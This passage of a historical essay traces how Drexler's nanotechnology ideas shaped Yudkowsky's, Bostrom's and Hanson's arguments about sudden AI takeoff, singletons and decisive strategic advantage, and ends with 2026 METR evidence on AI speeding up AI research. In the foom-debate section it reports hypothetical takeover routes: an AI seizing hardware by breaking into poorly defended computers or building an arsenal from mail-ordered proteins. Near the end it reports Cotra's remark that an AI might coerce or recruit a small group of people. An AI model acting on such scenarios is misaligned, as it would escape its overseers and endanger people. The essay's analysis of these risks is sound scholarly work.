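He named EURISKO as the best existing example of a seed AI. Drexler had relied on the same program, but Lenat's papers were available to anyone, so he may not have taken the example from Drexler. EURISKO was a weak example because it had a poor record of improving itself.

In a March 2000 message, Yudkowsky (2000) also planned for losing the race. He wished his correspondent luck in preventing a full-scale nanowar but called the task hopeless in the long run. He asked for the war to be delayed until at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, and for nanocomputers as soon as possible. He said he needed at least 10^17 operations a second for an AI, and probably 10^21 to get one by brute force, which would be enough for a hundred times human capacity at a hundred times human speed. His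 fallback was the loop from chapter 5 of *Engines*.

That July, in a thread called "No nanotech before AI", Yudkowsky argued that even crude versions of the technology could upset the military balance. Automated manufacture of plain diamond would give one side better fighter jets, and mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow soon after. He also worried that governments might classify nanocomputers as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers. Another list member replied that the United States was probably two to ten years ahead of other countries, and asked why that should change. Design-ahead was also going slowly, even among people who believed in it. The same member noted that *Nanosystems* was eight years old and nobody had yet produced an atom-by-atom design for a nanocomputer, although suitable software probably existed.

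The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began work in the same month, with Yudkowsky as its researcher. He soon marked much of the *Plan* obsolete, because a small private team now seemed able to build a seed AI without the open-source project and new industry he had proposed. His note changes the method but does not withdraw the aim of doing so before nanotechnology arrived. Foresight published news about the institute. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* called Yudkowsky a Senior Associate, Foresight's title for committed supporters.

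Some accounts also credit Foresight with introducing Yudkowsky to the investor Peter Thiel, later one of the institute's main donors. The 2000 program lists Luke Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, as the leader of a session on private digital currency. That makes the introduction plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

### Bostrom's singleton

Drexler's influence is best documented in Bostrom's case. Bostrom presented a paper on human extinction at Foresight's gathering in April 2001, and in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* he told Foresight's readers that it might become a Foresight white paper. In May he posted it to the extropians' list. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), cites *Engines* several times, always on nanotechnology. The citations cover destructive replicators, active shields and sealed laboratories, and the difficulty of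 regulating a technology that needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories.

Bostrom also used the assembler breakthrough to argue for a policy. He supposed that a leading laboratory had just built a fairly general assembler, that rivals were close behind, and that plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet because of "design-ahead efforts". Drexler's library of finished designs had been a reason to expect sudden abundance, but in Bostrom's scenario such designs would let anyone who obtained an assembler destroy the biosphere immediately. He concluded that responsible states might have to use force against a country that refused to accept controls.

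Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the likeliest sudden cause of human extinction and badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence to be developed before nanotechnology. He argued that superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defenses, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. He cited Moravec, Vinge, Yudkowsky and others on the risks of superintelligence, but not Drexler.

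The paper's appendix introduces the "singleton", a world with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Bostrom presented it as a way to stop evolutionary competition from weeding out everything people value, and did not cite Drexler there. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton could well form if one agency gained "a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology", and in a note to that sentence he cited Drexler's *Engines*.

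He therefore credited Drexler with a route to a singleton, but presented the concept of a singleton as his own. The two ideas do differ, because Drexler's leading force might share its assemblers or lose its lead, while a singleton is a settled state of the world. A singleton could also come about by treaty or through a moral code that everyone adopts.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" is closer to what Drexler feared. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay, traces the exact term to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. Drexler had also called the leading force's military power "decisive", but strategists use the word often, so it is much weaker evidence of a debt than the 2005 note. Bostrom (2009) still cited Drexler for nanotechnological weapons and Yudkowsky for superintelligent machines.

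### Arguments that did not need Drexler

Three other writers reached the idea of runaway AI, or much of the case for it, before *Engines* appeared. One of them, Vinge, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, dated his singularity argument to a one-page article in *Omni* in January 1983. There he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding.

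In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence". He imagined machines that could each do the work of the whole community of computer scientists, and assumed that people would keep buying more of them each year. If faster computers speed up the research that makes computers faster, growth becomes faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point". He took this as a sign that the equations would break down before then. Yudkowsky's three-year sum of 1996 is a simpler calculation of the same kind, and it owes more to this way of thinking than to anything in *Engines*, whether or not he had read Solomonoff.

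Moravec's forecast of computing power came before Drexler's *Engines*. He had been comparing the power of computers with that of brains since the 1970s, and Vinge used that comparison to date the Singularity. But Moravec reviewed *Engines* for *Technology Review* in October 1986, two years before he published *Mind Children*, his own book on the future of machine intelligence, so nothing he wrote after the review can be counted as independent of Drexler's book.

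## Would self-replicating factories or self-improving AI give one group a sudden lead?

In September 1999, Hanson, who had organized the 1998 debate on the Singularity, posted *Dreams of Autarky* to the extropians' list (Hanson 1999). He argued that hopes for self-copying factories and expectations of runaway AI rested on the same mistake of assuming autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. A factory that needs only raw materials and a research group that outgrows the whole world both have to do without the worldwide division of labor, which Hanson thought had made people rich.

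Hanson used the name "genie nanotech" for a small factory that makes most consumer goods, including more factories, from a few standard molecules. In a longer version of the essay, revised in 2001, he estimated that manufacturing took about 15 percent of GDP, and the physical capital for it about 5 percent. Control over atoms would directly lower the cost of only that capital. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, one device would have to automate the whole process, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would take AI "far more advanced than we presently possess". In *Engines*, the main job of AI was to design products. Hanson thought the factory would need AI too, so a working assembler alone would not set off Drexler's breakthrough.

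Hanson used the term "local singularity" (a local takeoff) for a scenario in which one small group makes sudden advances that help it make more, until it can take over everything. He objected that progress in each part of the world depends on progress in the others. For instance, chips get harder to design, but a richer world can afford to spend more on designing them. To gain such a lead, a group would need a technology that it could keep improving without outside help and that was powerful enough to conquer the world. "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description," he wrote.

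Hanson thought economic growth could speed up again, and he expected the whole economy to share in the faster growth. By his figures, the world economy had doubled every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years between farming and industry, and every fifteen years in the past century.

He also proposed that people picture the future as a self-sufficient tribe because their ancestors lived in one. Even if he was right, people can believe a true forecast for bad reasons. His economic argument is stronger, but it applies only while a group needs things it cannot make itself.

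### A factory that makes its own inputs

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

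Yudkowsky answered in the post "Total Nano Domination" that Engelbart's team had to buy its chips and electricity and could not improve either. A group's gains compound only in the work it does for itself, so it can grow faster alone as it takes over more of its supply chain. A molecular factory could take over nearly all of it, because atoms are ready-made parts and the factory could build its own solar cells. Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. Even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because it could not have made more of them. A nanofactory with a library of designs might have been enough, because it could build more nanofactories.

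He nevertheless thought that nanotechnology might arrive smoothly. A machine can make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from elsewhere. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from materials found around them, other countries would have machines that could copy themselves from prepared feedstock, and all of these countries would still have nuclear missiles.

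The other obstacle was the need to design and debug weapons or some other means of control. Yudkowsky supposed that a hundred groups were racing and one finished a week early. Its replicators might cover the Earth in two days, but the group would still need those designs to work. He thought Drexler had been properly cautious throughout *Nanosystems* except about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make software work. A library of designs created through design-ahead would remove this obstacle only if the designs worked with little testing.

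### One missing chip

A made-up example shows how much the last 1 percent matters. Suppose a company owns 1,000 machines, each of which can build another in a day from local materials, except for one chip that the company has to buy. The supplier delivers 1,000 chips a day. A second company also starts with 1,000 machines, but its machines make every part.

| Day | Machines that make every part | Machines that each need a bought chip |
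|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 | about 1.02 million | 11,000 |
| 20 | about 1.05 billion | 21,000 |

The company that buys chips can grow only as fast as its chip supply, so faster assembly would not help it. A stock of a million chips would let it keep pace for nine days.

Going from 25 to 99 percent makes the machines cheaper, but only the last step lets them multiply without the supplier. Hanson's argument therefore applies until someone learns to make the chip locally, and Yudkowsky's applies afterward. Whether the first company to do this keeps its lead depends on how quickly its machines double in number. If they double every day, 1,000 of them will outnumber a rival's million in ten days. If they double every year, that takes ten years, which gives the rival time to learn to make the chip too.

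### Why Yudkowsky expected AI to be less stable

In a comment during the debate, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological race. In the first, no group can pull away, even by keeping its discoveries secret. In the second, a group can pull away by keeping its discoveries secret, but sharing prevents this. In the third and most dangerous, one group can pull away even after everyone has shared what they know. He thought AI was the third kind and nanotechnology was probably the second.

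His main reason was feedback. If a constant effort improves something, its quality *y* rises linearly, *y = mt*. If every gain adds to the effort, then *dy/dt = my*, and quality grows exponentially, like compound interest. As in 1996, he argued that once computers did the research, growth in computing power would be unlikely to stay exponential and would probably either die out or run away. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

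More intermediate results are possible between those outcomes than he allowed. For instance, if the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of ability (*dy/dt = √y*), ability grows with the square of time. Progress then gets faster every year without exploding, and many other rates of diminishing returns give similar curves.

Another reason was that an AI could suddenly acquire far more hardware. Yudkowsky described a program improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cluster. A successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, while the brains of human ancestors took five million years to grow about fivefold. He also expected AI projects to have trouble using one another's improvements because their designs would differ so much.

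To show how much a small lead might matter, Yudkowsky imagined countries racing to run copies of human minds on computers. One country succeeds a day before the others, with copies that think 10,000 times faster than people. In an hour the copies do about a year's work on making themselves faster. Yudkowsky said he did not believe in this future. The example also assumes that nanotechnology has already supplied the computers. If the first copies ran at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would give them less than fifteen minutes of a researcher's time.

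Hanson replied that any technology can become winner-take-all if people expect their rivals to treat it that way. He said Yudkowsky therefore needed a separate argument that AI was more prone to this than other inventions, and that he had not yet seen one. He also denied that manufacturing was becoming more local. For bulk materials, a plant's output grows roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. Fully automated factories could still specialize and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky offered computers as a counterexample, since they do most jobs on their own general-purpose chips even though sending data to distant specialized machines is very cheap.

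Hanson remarked that an AI would find it harder to build an arsenal unnoticed if manufacturing stayed spread out. Yudkowsky thought an AI could start with a few proteins ordered by mail, because ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories that can already copy themselves. Hanson thought this assumed extreme intelligence in a week-old machine. Drexler had also started from proteins in 1981, but he expected engineers to take decades to get from them to assemblers. In this exchange, Yudkowsky's AI still relied on something like an assembler to turn its lead in thinking into power over the physical world.

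### Drexler's later view of AI

Drexler returned to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. He thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that it did not require any one program to rewrite itself. Separate AI services would each do part of the work, and some of them would develop new services. A translation program, for example, need not contain the tools that built it, and its developers can test it thoroughly before anyone uses it.

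Drexler has kept to this view since. *About the Author* lists him as currently a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, where he works on the geopolitics of advanced AI. In his newsletter essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he writes that recursive improvement has already begun. Programmers used to work out by hand the derivatives needed to train each kind of neural network. Once software did this for them, many more people could build such networks, which helped bring about the deep learning that now produces better research tools. Drexler describes the pattern as "a gradual accumulation of capabilities, not sudden systemic leaps". He adds that removing one bottleneck helps only a little, but that removing all of them would be a revolution.

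These services resemble the automated engineering in chapter 5 of *Engines* more than the explosion of capability in chapter 11. But a single company or state could own most of them. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that automated research is compatible with strong centralization, that accelerating progress could lead to such centralization, and that AI could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. His account no longer included a self-improving agent, but his earlier worry about a leading force still applied.

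### Factories after the intelligence explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reverse the order of events in *Engines*. They work at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Drexler expected assemblers to build the computers that would make AI so fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate research first and physical work later, because there is more data on office work and because anyone who has trained a model can run millions of copies at once, while a million robots take years to build. They divide the growth that follows into three stages:

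- AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold.
- Robots replace the workers, and at first their number doubles in roughly a year.
- Nanotechnology comes last, with doubling times of days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a whole set of factories to replicate together, each making parts for the others, rather than a single robot copying itself. The self-sufficient unit might therefore be as large as a national economy. They also estimate that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the time would keep halving after every three. After eighteen doublings, in a little under six years, there would be about 262,000 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling in less than six days. The calculation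 ignores shortages of materials, and they call their paper a rough research note.

They warn that a nation leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. But the nation that leads in AI may not lead in factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

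How soon nanotechnology follows advanced AI also depends on how hard it is to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, considers it quite plausible that automated research would make AI improve very quickly. But it sees only weak evidence in comparisons with fast-breeding fruit flies, which Davidson and Hadshar use for their fastest doubling times. It wants researchers to choose a technology, state the number and ability of the AI workers, and estimate how long those workers would need. In effect, this is Drexler's design-ahead with an added estimate of development time. The one public example Epoch AI could find was Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with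 plenty of robot labor might double in weeks.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

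Lee's argument is a modern version of Hanson's. Lee argues that machines may do 99 percent of a job, but someone still has to be there to do the rest, whether at a mine in Chile or elsewhere in the economy. Chip factories also depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all their workers disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that more intelligent systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

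She guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people and would like researchers to track how that number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

### AI research in 2026

AI has begun to speed up AI research, but estimates of how much vary widely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR in November on skills that AI research needs. METR had earlier found that the length of task AI could complete, measured by how long it takes people, doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced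 none that METR's staff considered useful. These results measure ability, and much of the gain could come from more money and chips. The AI company Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems speeds up its work, but that no system can yet develop its own successor unaided. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes a METR study that found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on more complex work is uncertain. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI has probably sped up AI research a good deal, at least at Anthropic,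 but a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the feedback "could go either way" once AI does all the research, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it.

The figures are much weaker evidence on whether one company could leave the others behind. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its rivals could use its methods, which counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that AI projects would have trouble borrowing from one another. But if useful methods stay secret, one company can pull ahead where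 sharing would have kept the race close. Such a company would still have to wait for chips, even if its AI did all its research. Cotra notes that AI companies increasingly design their own chips but still depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and that TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects.
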